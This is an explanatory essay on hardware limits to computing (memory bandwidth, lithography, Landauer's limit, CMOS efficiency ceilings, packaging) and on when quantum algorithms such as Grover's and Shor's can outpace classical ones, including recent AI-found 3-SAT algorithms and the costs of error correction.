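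Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, limits language models most when they generate text. A model produces one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each, so Nvidia describes this phase as fundamentally limited by memory. In training, Rubin does 3.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as its predecessor, Blackwell, but its memory bandwidth is only between 2.4 and 2.8 times as high, depending on which of Nvidia's figures is right. To be fully used, Rubin therefore has to do more operations on each byte it fetches than Blackwell did. Much of the growth in bandwidth came from wider connections to the memory chips. The memory chips themselves improve slowly, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later* estimates that their density doubles about once a decade. That is still faster than its author had expected, and growth could speed up again because manufacturers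 plan to build memory cells in layers.

Lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, gets more expensive with each generation. The finest line spacing a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture of its optics, which measures how wide a cone of light they take in. Current extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so they can't print lines and gaps narrower than about 10 nanometres in one exposure. "High-NA" machines, with an aperture of 0.55, can print them at about 6 nanometres. Without a High-NA machine, patterns finer than about 10 nanometres take several exposures, and each extra exposure adds cost and defects.

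Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 "1.3nm" & A12 "1.2nm" Nodes For 2029* reports that TSMC will do without these machines, ASML's most expensive, through 2029. Imec expects the industry to need them from A14 on, and possibly an even larger type for A3. The industry's roadmap has delayed 8-nanometre lines from 2028 to 2033. This could mean that shrinking is failing, or that manufacturers found cheaper ways to add density, such as backside power. Both explanations have some support. Intel says that backside power let it keep its finest wires wider and use up to 44 per cent fewer masks to print two wiring layers. But Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* reports that manufacturing costs are now rising sharply with each generation, whereas Moore's original argument relied on them falling.

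### Energy per operation and Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, another IBM researcher, showed that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Before the erasure, the bit could have been 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, and the surroundings have to take up at least that much entropy as heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is

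1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit. By Nvidia's specifications, a 100-megawatt data center can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the rest of the building's power use. Each GPU performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, so one operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 25 million times the limit. A 16-bit operation uses about nine times as much energy as a 4-bit one.

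Better transistors can't close most of that gap, because one FLOP requires a long series of bit operations. Ho and colleagues count about 300 transistors in a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. Perhaps 30 of them switch in any one multiplication, though control circuits and other overheads could raise the number that switch to 3,000. If each switching transistor erased one bit at Landauer's limit, a 4-bit operation would need between 9 × 10⁻²⁰ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Rubin uses 8,000 to 800,000 times as much.

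The need for reliability further reduces the room for improvement. The chance that random thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's limit, where E is kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so a transistor could not reliably store a bit. Ho and colleagues allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, which is 10 to 350 times the limit. Counting only transistor switching, this would allow a 24-fold to about 80,000-fold improvement on Rubin.

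Moving data takes more energy than computing with it. In Ho and colleagues' survey of modern chips, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6, and fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations.

### Published estimates of the ceiling

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the standard technology of digital chips. They calculated the energy of a 4-bit operation as the number of switches times the energy of each, plus the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They set a wide range for each quantity and sampled values at random many times to get a spread of results. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy, the maximum efficiency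 is about 207 times that of the H100. Their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

Three years later, chips have achieved little of that improvement. When the whole data center's energy use is counted, Rubin performs 1.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, about 340 times below the central estimate. For 16-bit operations, it is about 180 times below the corresponding estimate. The gaps differ because Rubin does 4-bit operations only about nine times as fast as 16-bit ones, while the study assumed that 4-bit operations use one-sixteenth as much energy.

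The central estimate relies on wires much shorter than any on the current roadmap. Ho and colleagues allow the gate spacing to fall as low as 2.5 nanometres, the capacitance of wires to fall tenfold and the voltage to fall to 0.1 volts. Imec expects a spacing of 39 nanometres in 2038. With a spacing of 38 nanometres, a voltage of 0.6 volts and today's capacitance, the same formula gives between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The middle of that range is only 17 times Rubin's efficiency. A forecaster who trusts the roadmap should therefore plan for a further 10- to 100-fold gain in efficiency, and treat 200-fold as what physics permits if manufacturers find a way to build much smaller circuits.

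The rate of progress may matter more than the limit. The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 207-fold gain from 2023 would take until the mid-2040s. But the new processes contribute less than half of that rate. If a new process arrives every three years and cuts power by 30 per cent, efficiency improves by about 13 per cent a year, and the same gain would take about 45 years.

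Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the growth in their speed. It then extrapolated both trends to their limits. Transistors could shrink to between 0.7 and 3 nanometres (using process names as a proxy for actual size), and the number of transistors per core could not fall far below the lowest in the data. The median dates for reaching these two limits were 2030 and 2033. The paper predicted that GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, excluding matrix units.

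Chips released since then fit the forecast surprisingly well. Nvidia lists 67 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s for the H100's generation, 80 trillion for Blackwell and 130 trillion for Rubin, so the leading chip entered the predicted range in 2026. But Rubin needs two compute dies to reach that speed, and its 32-bit speed per die is no higher than in 2022. This looks like the plateau, but it happened because Nvidia chose to use its new transistors for matrix units, which the model excluded and whose performance has soared. The forecast was reasonable for 32-bit performance without matrix units, but that measure no longer matters for AI.

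Estimates are higher when they allow for other technologies. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adopts the 200-fold figure for today's kind of chip and estimates a total gain of about six orders of magnitude for technology that approaches Landauer's limit. Reversible computing might go further still. It avoids erasing bits, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply, and it charges circuits gradually to recover most of the energy. Charging a wire ten times more slowly wastes roughly a tenth as much energy. But a slower chip does fewer calculations per second, so buyers would need more chips, and reversible circuits so far exist only on a small scale.

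Energy also limits how cheap compute can get. In 2023, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. If such chips became free but no more efficient, compute would get only 11 times cheaper.

### Is Moore's law over?

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said for years that Moore's law is dead. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" even as demand for chips breaks records. Imec, which works to keep scaling going, acknowledges in *Logic CMOS scaling* that smaller dimensions no longer bring the performance gains they used to. It still expects the industry to continue scaling for at least another decade, with help from stacking and from designing chips and processes together.

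Those who expect progress to continue can point to transistor counts. The H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, a 4.2-fold increase in four years, which is slightly faster than doubling every two years. Putting two dies in one package accounts for a factor of two, so the number of transistors per die took nearly four years to double.

Packages will keep growing. A lithography machine can expose only about 8 square centimetres at a time, an area known as a reticle, and no single die can be larger. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. It plans a 40-reticle system the size of a whole wafer for 2029, though in 2025 it had scheduled its wafer-sized product for 2027. Intel plans packages of more than 12 reticles by 2028.

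A larger package saves energy on communication, because sending a bit off the chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules and more of the data can stay inside the package. It does not make computing cheaper the way a smaller transistor did, since 14 reticles of silicon cost at least as much in one package as in several. Optical links save energy over longer distances by carrying data between racks as light. TSMC says that building the optical parts into the package doubles their power efficiency and cuts the delay tenfold compared with a plug-in module on the circuit board, and it planned to start production in 2026. Stacking logic on logic shortens the wires further, but heat becomes a problem soonest there.

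Specialised design has contributed the most so far. Nvidia cites a benchmark by the cloud company CoreWeave in which Rubin systems generated ten times as much text per megawatt as the previous generation. No single component improved by that much, so the gain must come from combining faster arithmetic, faster memory, better networking and new software. Nvidia chose which benchmark to publicise, so a typical customer will probably see a smaller gain. Even half the reported gain would far exceed the gain from the new manufacturing process.

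Further specialisation would probably improve chips by less than a factor of ten. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can do at once. If a third of them are used for that operation, that is about 49,000, compared with about 4,800 for a bare multiplier. Removing all the overhead would therefore gain a factor of ten, but no real chip could remove all of it. Number formats have already shrunk from 16 bits to 4, so they cannot get much shorter.

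Transistors are now improving slowly, as the sceptics say, and the announced processes are the best evidence of this. AI chips can still improve quickly, as the optimists argue, probably until about 2030, because the packages and optical links for the next few generations are already on order or in production. After that, the case for fast progress depends on methods that nobody has yet used in volume production. At the pace of current roadmaps, fifteen years of better processes would multiply transistor density by about four and energy efficiency by about six. For price-performance to keep growing at its recent rate over that period, most of the gain would have to come from better design, better packaging and lower profit margins.

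## Which problems can a quantum computer speed up?

If better chips become harder to make after about 2030, quantum computers could in principle make up some of the shortfall in computing power. But they help only on problems where a quantum algorithm needs fewer steps than the best classical one, and the speedup ranges from none to exponential depending on the problem.

### Grover's search

In 1996, Lov Grover of Bell Labs published an algorithm for unstructured search, in which a program can check any one of N candidates, exactly one passes, and the failures give no hint of where to look next. A classical program can only try the candidates one at a time, so it needs about N/2 checks on average.

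For N = one million, twenty qubits are enough to give every candidate its own reading. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start with an equal superposition. Every candidate has an amplitude of 1/√N = 0.001, so a reading would find the right one with a probability of one in a million.
2. Mark the right candidate. The computer runs the checking program once on the whole superposition, which flips the right candidate's amplitude to −0.001. The probabilities have not changed yet.
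3. Reflect every amplitude about the average, by replacing it with twice the average minus itself. The average is still almost exactly 0.001, so a wrong candidate stays at about 0.001, while the right one goes to 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times, which is 785 times, and then read the qubits.

The reflection does not require knowing which candidate is right. The computer applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit, flips the sign of the amplitude for every reading except all zeros, and applies the Hadamard gates again.

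| Rounds | Amplitude of the right candidate | Probability of reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0009% |
| 100 | 0.200 | 4% |
| 393 | 0.708 | 50% |
| 785 | 1.000 | over 99.9999% |
| 1,570 | 0.0006 | 0.00004% |

A classical search would take about 500,000 checks. The quantum search is faster because each early round adds about 0.002 to the amplitude, and probability is the square of amplitude. After k rounds, the amplitude is sin((2k + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N. It peaks when the angle (2k + 1)θ reaches π/2, which gives the (π/4)√N in step 4. Further rounds move the angle past π/2, and after 1,570 rounds a random guess would be more likely to succeed. If M candidates pass instead of one, the best number of rounds falls to about (π/4)√(N/M).

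### Why no quantum algorithm can search faster

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that any quantum algorithm for unstructured search needs a number of checks proportional to √N. They compared two runs of the same algorithm, one in which no candidate passes and one in which candidate x passes. The runs differ only because each check in the second run flips the sign of x's amplitude. Each flip moves the state by at most twice x's amplitude at that moment.

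To tell the two cases apart with certainty, the algorithm has to move the two states a distance of √2 apart, which is the distance between the tips of two perpendicular arrows of length 1 that start at the same point. This must hold wherever the right candidate is, so the distances for all N positions must add up to at least √2 × N. The squares of the N amplitudes add up to 1, so the amplitudes add up to at most √N. One check therefore contributes at most 2√N to the total, and the algorithm needs at least (√2 × N) ÷ (2√N) ≈ 0.71√N checks, or about 707 for a million candidates. Christof Zalka closed the small remaining gap in 1999 by showing that Grover's count is the best possible.

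The proof assumes that the algorithm learns about the candidates only by running the check, so it does not apply to an algorithm that can also examine how the checking program works.

### Optimisation and sampling

Many of the speedups proposed for business and engineering problems extend Grover's algorithm, and they are quadratic too. To find the best of N options, a quantum computer keeps the best one so far, searches for a better one, and repeats, which takes about √N checks in total. Sampling gets a similar speedup. Estimating an average to within an error ε takes about 1/ε² random samples on a classical computer, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. A quantum method called amplitude estimation takes about 1/ε steps. For an error of 0.001, that means thousands of steps instead of about a million samples.

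However, a classical program for a real optimisation problem usually rules out whole groups of bad options at once, so a quantum algorithm has to compete with that program rather than with a search that checks every option. Each quantum step also takes far longer than a classical one, which can cancel a quadratic speedup.

### Shor's algorithm and hidden periods

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring large numbers is exponentially faster than Grover's search because it exploits a pattern. To factor 21, take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. The sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, and then it starts again at 1, so its period is 6. Half of 6 is 3, and 2³ = 8. Since 8² leaves a remainder of 1, the product (8 − 1)(8 + 1) = 63 is a multiple of 21. The numbers 7 and 9 must therefore share factors with 21, and a quick classical calculation extracts 7 and 3. (For an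 unlucky choice of base this fails, and the user tries another.)

Finding the period is the hard part, because for a number hundreds of digits long, the period can be almost as large as the number itself. The quantum computer prepares a superposition of many exponents, here 0 to 511, and calculates the remainder for each. Suppose it then reads the remainder and gets 8. The exponents left in the superposition are 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on, spaced 6 apart. Reading one of them now would be useless, because the starting point is random.

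Instead, the computer applies a quantum Fourier transform, an operation that converts a regular spacing into peaks at predictable readings. Each new amplitude is the sum of one contribution from each remaining exponent. At most readings the contributions point in different directions and cancel, but they reinforce each other near multiples of 512 ÷ 6, such as 85 and 427. The random starting point rotates all the contributions by the same angle, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. From a reading of 85, a classical program finds that 85/512 is close to 1/6 and recovers the period, 6. Some readings give only a factor of the period (256/512 is 1/2, which gives 2), so the user runs the algorithm again.

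With ordinary multiplication methods, Shor's algorithm factors an n-bit number in about n³ steps. No comparably fast classical method is known, but nobody has proved that none exists. In *The vast world of quantum advantage*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) base the case for a real speedup on the decades that cryptographers have spent looking for such a method, with trillions of dollars of commerce depending on the answer. Their failure to find one is strong evidence, though weaker than a proof, that no such method exists.

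### Simulating quantum matter

Chemists and physicists want to predict how electrons and atoms behave together. Each electron has a property called spin, with one amplitude for "up" and one for "down", much like a qubit. A system of n interacting spins has 2ⁿ amplitudes. Storing them for 50 spins takes about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and each additional spin doubles that. Richard Feynman suggested in 1981 that a machine made of quantum parts could avoid this problem, since n qubits also have 2ⁿ amplitudes.

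Seth Lloyd worked out a general method for simulating materials on a quantum computer in 1996. The energy of a material is usually a sum of many terms, each involving only a few neighbouring particles. The quantum computer applies each term in turn for a short simulated interval, then repeats the sequence. In the material, the terms act simultaneously, so applying them one at a time introduces an error, but shorter intervals reduce it. A chain of 100 spins has 99 neighbouring pairs, so 1,000 intervals take 99,000 small operations. An exact classical simulation would have to update about 10³⁰ amplitudes at every interval.

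Simulation also avoids two weaknesses of quantum computers. The description of the material is short, so there is little data to load. Physicists usually want a single quantity, such as the average magnetisation, which they can get by repeating the run and averaging the readings.

The table shows how the work grows when each problem becomes twice as hard. The classical factoring figure is based on estimates of code-breaking effort from NIST, the US standards agency.

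| Change in the problem | Classical work grows | Quantum work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Search twice as many candidates | 2× | 1.4× |
| Estimate an average with half the error | 4× | 2× |
| Factor a number of 2,048 bits instead of 1,024 | about 4 billion × | about 8× |
| Simulate 100 spins exactly instead of 50 | about 10¹⁵ × | about 4× |

The last row compares the quantum method with exact classical simulation. Classical approximations work well for many materials because the particles are often only weakly entangled (entanglement is the quantum correlation that prevents us from describing each particle separately). The exponential advantage applies to the cases those approximations cannot handle.

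Finding a physical system's lowest possible energy is hard even for quantum computers, according to Huang and colleagues. But a cold environment usually brings a real system only to a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change can lower. Huang and colleagues report that quantum computers can find such states efficiently and that classical computers cannot, assuming that quantum computers can solve at least some problems exponentially faster.

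### Why larger speedups need structure

Researchers can prove the firmest limits on quantum speedups in the query model. In this model, an algorithm looks up bits of a hidden input string, and researchers count only these look-ups, called queries. A function is total if it is defined for every possible string. Grover's algorithm computes a total function, whether the string contains a 1. The Deutsch–Jozsa problem is not total, because it guarantees that the bits are either all equal or evenly split between 0s and 1s, which excludes a string with three 0s and one 1.

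For total functions, Scott Aaronson, Shalev Ben-David, Robin Kothari, Shravas Rao and Avishay Tal proved in 2020 that the quantum speedup over deterministic classical algorithms is at most a fourth power, which rules out an exponential speedup. If a quantum algorithm needs Q queries, a classical algorithm that uses no randomness and never errs needs at most a constant times Q⁴. For example, if the quantum algorithm needs 1,000 queries, the classical one needs at most 10¹² times that constant.

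The proof uses two measures of a function's complexity. The first is the function's degree when written as a polynomial in the input bits. The second, block sensitivity, is the largest number of separate groups of bits, on any one input, such that flipping any single group changes the answer. The number of classical queries needed is at most the product of the two measures. Each measure is at most proportional to Q², so the product is at most proportional to Q⁴. The bound on block sensitivity follows from the limit on search, because detecting whether any group has been flipped amounts to searching among the groups. The bound on degree follows from a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019.

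Andris Ambainis and colleagues had already constructed a total function with a gap of almost exactly this size, so nobody can lower the exponent. Their function is artificial, and the speedup is smaller for more natural problems. For search, a quantum computer needs roughly the square root of the number of queries a classical computer needs. To determine whether the number of 1s is even or odd, it needs half as many queries as a classical computer.

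A quantum algorithm with a larger advantage must therefore use some property that its input is guaranteed to have. Shor's algorithm, for example, relies on a sequence that repeats at a fixed interval, which almost no random sequence does.

A newer theorem shows that not every guarantee is enough. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Ambainis posed in 2009. The result implies that for yes-or-no questions, a classical program can match any quantum algorithm on most input strings with only polynomially more queries. Aaronson (2026) sketches the argument in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. By the new theorem, any such polynomial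 that is not almost constant has at least one bit with a substantial influence on its value. The classical program queries that bit, fills in the answer, and repeats this with the next influential bit until the polynomial is almost constant.

Aaronson rightly rejects the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's claim that the proof killed "the dream of quantum supremacy", meaning the hope that quantum computers will outperform classical ones. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about mostly patternless data, where few experts expected a large speedup anyway. It does not affect factoring, which depends on a periodic pattern, or the simulation of matter, which generally involves no hidden string. It also does not cover problems that require finding any one of many acceptable answers. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum speedup for one such problem, even with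 random data.

### Newer candidates in optimisation

Faster optimisation would matter more commercially than faster factoring, so researchers have looked for structure in optimisation problems that a quantum computer could exploit. One recent candidate method is decoded quantum interferometry. It prepares a superposition of possible solutions in which those that meet more of the constraints tend to have larger amplitudes. This requires solving a decoding problem, which means working out which symbols in a garbled message are wrong. Fast decoders already exist for some codes, such as the Reed–Solomon codes used in QR codes, and an optimisation problem that matches one of these codes can benefit from the method.

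The best example so far is optimal polynomial intersection, the task of choosing a polynomial's coefficients so that its value falls in a permitted set at as many points as possible. Suppose there are ten times as many points as coefficients, and half of all values are permitted at each point. A standard classical method gets a permitted value at a tenth of the points by design and at half of the others by luck, for a total of 55 per cent. The quantum method should reach about 72 per cent. According to Huang and colleagues, no classical algorithm known in 2025 did as well. Researchers do not yet know how many useful problems have this form.

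*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (Kapit, Love and colleagues, 2025) lists several other methods that promise more than a quadratic speedup, all of which depend on the structure of particular problems. Kapit's own method, spectrally filtered quantum optimisation, appears to give an exponential speedup in approximate theory and in simulations. He acknowledges that it may need exponential time on larger problems, or fail on some of them. A quantum method is also worth little where classical programs already get close to the best solution. Kapit and colleagues point out that a delivery company would be unlikely to pay for weeks of supercomputing to shorten its routes by 1 per cent.

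### Classical algorithms improve too

A quantum speedup is measured against the best classical algorithm known at the time, so a better classical algorithm can shrink it. Starting in 2018, researchers found classical methods that matched several supposedly exponential quantum speedups in machine learning. A more famous comparison, for a problem called 3-SAT, changed in October 2026.

The task in 3-SAT is to find out whether any setting of n on-off switches satisfies every rule in a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches. A rule might require that switch 2 is on, switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every classical algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

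OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis with algorithms that their AI models had found. In the title of Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), o(n) means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(c·n log log n/√(log n)) for some constant c, apart from smaller factors.

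Grover's algorithm searches all 2ⁿ settings in about 2^(n/2) steps, so the new classical algorithms are faster for large enough n. But a classical algorithm that Uwe Schöning published in 1999 was already faster than Grover's. It starts from random settings and repeatedly flips a switch in a broken rule.

| Method | Approximate steps | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Try every setting | 2ⁿ | 10³⁰ |
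| Grover's search over every setting | 1.414ⁿ | 10¹⁵ |
| Schöning's classical algorithm | 1.334ⁿ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Schöning's algorithm with a Grover speedup | 1.155ⁿ | 2 × 10⁶ |

The new algorithms eventually overtake those in every row, including the last. A Grover speedup replaces repeated random guesses. The new algorithms calculate the exact number of solutions without guessing, so there is no obvious way to speed them up this way.

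Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. The puzzle is to count the settings of three on/off switches that satisfy two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3". Five of the eight settings do, but the puzzle does not split into independent parts because the rules share switch 2. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, which makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits and the count is simply 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the slope of −2, the algorithm can work back to the true count of 5 at T = 0. For large puzzles the formula is a curve instead of a line, and most of the difficulty lies in finding enough values of T at which the puzzle nearly splits.

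This is compatible with the proof that Grover's search is optimal. That proof covers algorithms that can only test whether a setting passes, while the new method reads and rewrites the rules. If the rules were hidden, a classical computer would still need about 2ⁿ tests and a quantum computer about 2^(n/2).

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's algorithm has any practical effect for now. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves Anthropic's algorithm and calculates how large a problem must be before the improved version beats the best earlier classical algorithms. With as many rules as switches, the problem must have about 2⁴²⁰ (10¹²⁶) rules, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dias and Lima found that OpenAI's algorithm, with a limited number of rules per switch, has no guaranteed gain over trying every setting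 until the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

The algorithm needs even larger puzzles to beat Grover's search. If its running time on a puzzle with n switches is 2^(Cn/√(ln n)) for some constant C, it falls below brute-force search's 2ⁿ once ln n exceeds C², but below Grover's 2^(n/2) only once ln n exceeds 4C². The number of switches needed to beat Grover's search therefore has about four times as many digits as the number needed to beat brute force.

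Better constants alone will not produce a usable algorithm, because Majdoddin proved that a family of algorithms, including Anthropic's, cannot gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. That would take a new idea, though AI models have been producing those quickly. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted ETH for years, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, but thinks it could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas.

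The refutation extends to some problems but not others. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard problems about networks, among the problems that now have subexponential classical algorithms. But Fortnow points out that the result brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The best classical algorithm for n cities still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, while a quantum algorithm that Ambainis and colleagues published in 2019 takes about 1.728ⁿ, so that quantum advantage remains. Even for 3-SAT, classical progress may stop soon. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues consider it plausible that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.9.

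Some evidence for the power of quantum computers has weakened. In 2018 Cupjin Huang, Michael Newman and Mario Szegedy argued that calculating the exact output probabilities of an n-qubit circuit takes a classical computer close to 2ⁿ steps. They assumed a stronger form of ETH, which has now been disproved too. Their conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow notes of such results in general, but it needs a new argument. The case for Shor's algorithm never depended on ETH, since classical factoring methods have been subexponential for decades and Shor's algorithm is still far faster.

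## When does a quantum speedup outweigh slow quantum operations?

One logic operation on an error-corrected quantum computer will probably take tens to hundreds of microseconds, while an ordinary chip does the equivalent in well under a nanosecond. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer is therefore faster only on problems so large that even it would usually need months or years to solve them. With larger speedups, it can be faster on problems that it solves within hours.

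### How error correction works

Computers usually protect data by comparing spare copies. That doesn't work for qubits, because no machine can copy a qubit in an unknown state, and reading a qubit erases its amplitudes. But a quantum computer can check whether two qubits agree without reading either.

Suppose three physical qubits store one logical qubit, with amplitude a for the reading 000 and amplitude b for 111. The computer measures whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. Both answers are "yes" for 000 and for 111, so the measurements give no information about a and b and leave them unchanged. If a stray electric field then flips the middle qubit, the possible readings become 010 and 101, and both answers change to "no". Assuming only one qubit flipped, it must be the middle one, and flipping it back restores the state.

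This small code misses errors that flip the sign of an amplitude. The surface code, the most widely studied design for superconducting qubits, lays the qubits out in a grid and uses two kinds of check, one for each type of error. Its code distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without showing up in any check. A logical qubit takes about 2 × distance² physical qubits. Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, use a standard approximation for how often it fails:

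logical error rate ≈ 0.03 × (p ÷ 0.01)^((distance + 1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate. At p = 0.001, raising the distance by two makes errors ten times rarer. Distance 11 takes about 240 physical qubits and gives an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, while distance 31 takes about 1,900 and gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. If p is above 0.01, known as the threshold, a larger code makes errors more frequent.

### Why a Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds

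Each round of checks takes a few physical gates and a measurement. McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues (2025), in *The Fast for the Curious*, put the time per round at 1.1 microseconds on recent superconducting hardware. The checks can give wrong answers, so to tell false alarms from real errors, the computer repeats the round about as many times as the code distance during each logical operation. At distance 25, one simple logical operation therefore takes about 28 microseconds.

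A classical processor has to work out which errors occurred from the pattern of check results, a task called decoding. If it decodes more slowly than new results arrive, a backlog builds up and the computation stalls. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan by US Department of Energy laboratories, projects that one large quantum computer will need up to 50 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) of classical computing for decoding and control. Fifty H100s deliver about that much on 16-bit numbers.

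The most resource-intensive operations also need specially prepared states. Many logical gates, including the Hadamard gate, belong to a group called Clifford gates, which need relatively few resources. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains only Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one other kind. This is usually the Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit if the first two are both 1, or the simpler T gate. The surface code has no direct way to perform either. Instead, part of the machine, called a factory, prepares "magic states", and each gate uses one up.

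Fresh magic states are about as noisy as physical qubits, so the factory must purify them. One standard procedure turns fifteen copies with an error rate of 10⁻³ into one copy with an error rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, and a factory may run several such stages. Using the finished state involves a measurement, and half the time the result requires a correction. The next gate may have to wait until the processor decodes that result and sends back an instruction. McArdle and colleagues call this delay the reaction time.

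Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, added up these costs for a modest superconducting machine. With the best factory design they knew, a Toffoli gate took 5.5 rounds of checks for each unit of code distance. They assumed a distance of 30, enough for billions of gates at a physical error rate of 0.001, and a microsecond per round:

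30 × 5.5 × 1 µs = 165 µs, or about 170 µs.

The logical clock speed is then about 6,000 Toffoli gates per second. Trapped ions would be about 100 times slower, at 17 milliseconds per gate. On a silicon chip, the comparable operation uses a few transistors and takes well under a nanosecond.

The difference is just as large for whole calculations. McArdle and colleagues describe a design that adds two 33-bit numbers in 64 logical steps of 25 microseconds each, or 1.6 milliseconds. An ordinary processor's built-in addition circuit takes less than a nanosecond, so it is more than a million times faster.

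### The break-even condition

Suppose a quantum algorithm has to run some subroutine M times, such as the checking program in Grover's search, and a classical algorithm has to run its own version M^d times. The speedup is quadratic if d is 2 and a fourth power if d is 4. Each call takes a time t_Q on the quantum computer and t_C on one classical processor, and using many processors speeds up the classical program by a factor of S. The quantum computer finishes first if

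M × t_Q < M^d × t_C ÷ S.

Dividing both sides by M and rearranging gives the number of calls beyond which it wins:

M > (t_Q × S ÷ t_C)^(1/(d − 1)).

At the break-even point, the quantum computer makes exactly that many calls, so its running time is t_Q times the right-hand side. A smaller problem would finish sooner on the classical computer.

Babbush and colleagues first considered a subroutine of only 100 Toffoli gates. That is close to the minimum for a hard search, because the reflection step in Grover's algorithm alone takes roughly one Toffoli per qubit. At 170 microseconds per Toffoli, each quantum call takes 17 milliseconds. They allowed the classical processor one clock cycle per Toffoli, or 33 nanoseconds per call at 3 GHz. This favours the quantum computer, since many operations a processor does in one cycle would take thousands of Toffolis. The quantum call takes about 520,000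 times as long as the classical one, so a quadratic speedup breaks even after about 520,000 quantum calls, which take 2.4 hours.

But this comparison is with one processor core, and most problems with a quadratic speedup are easy to divide among many. The quantum computer would probably need thousands of processors for decoding anyway. If 3,000 processors work on the problem instead, the break-even time becomes 3,000 times longer, about 300 days, which Babbush and colleagues round to a year.

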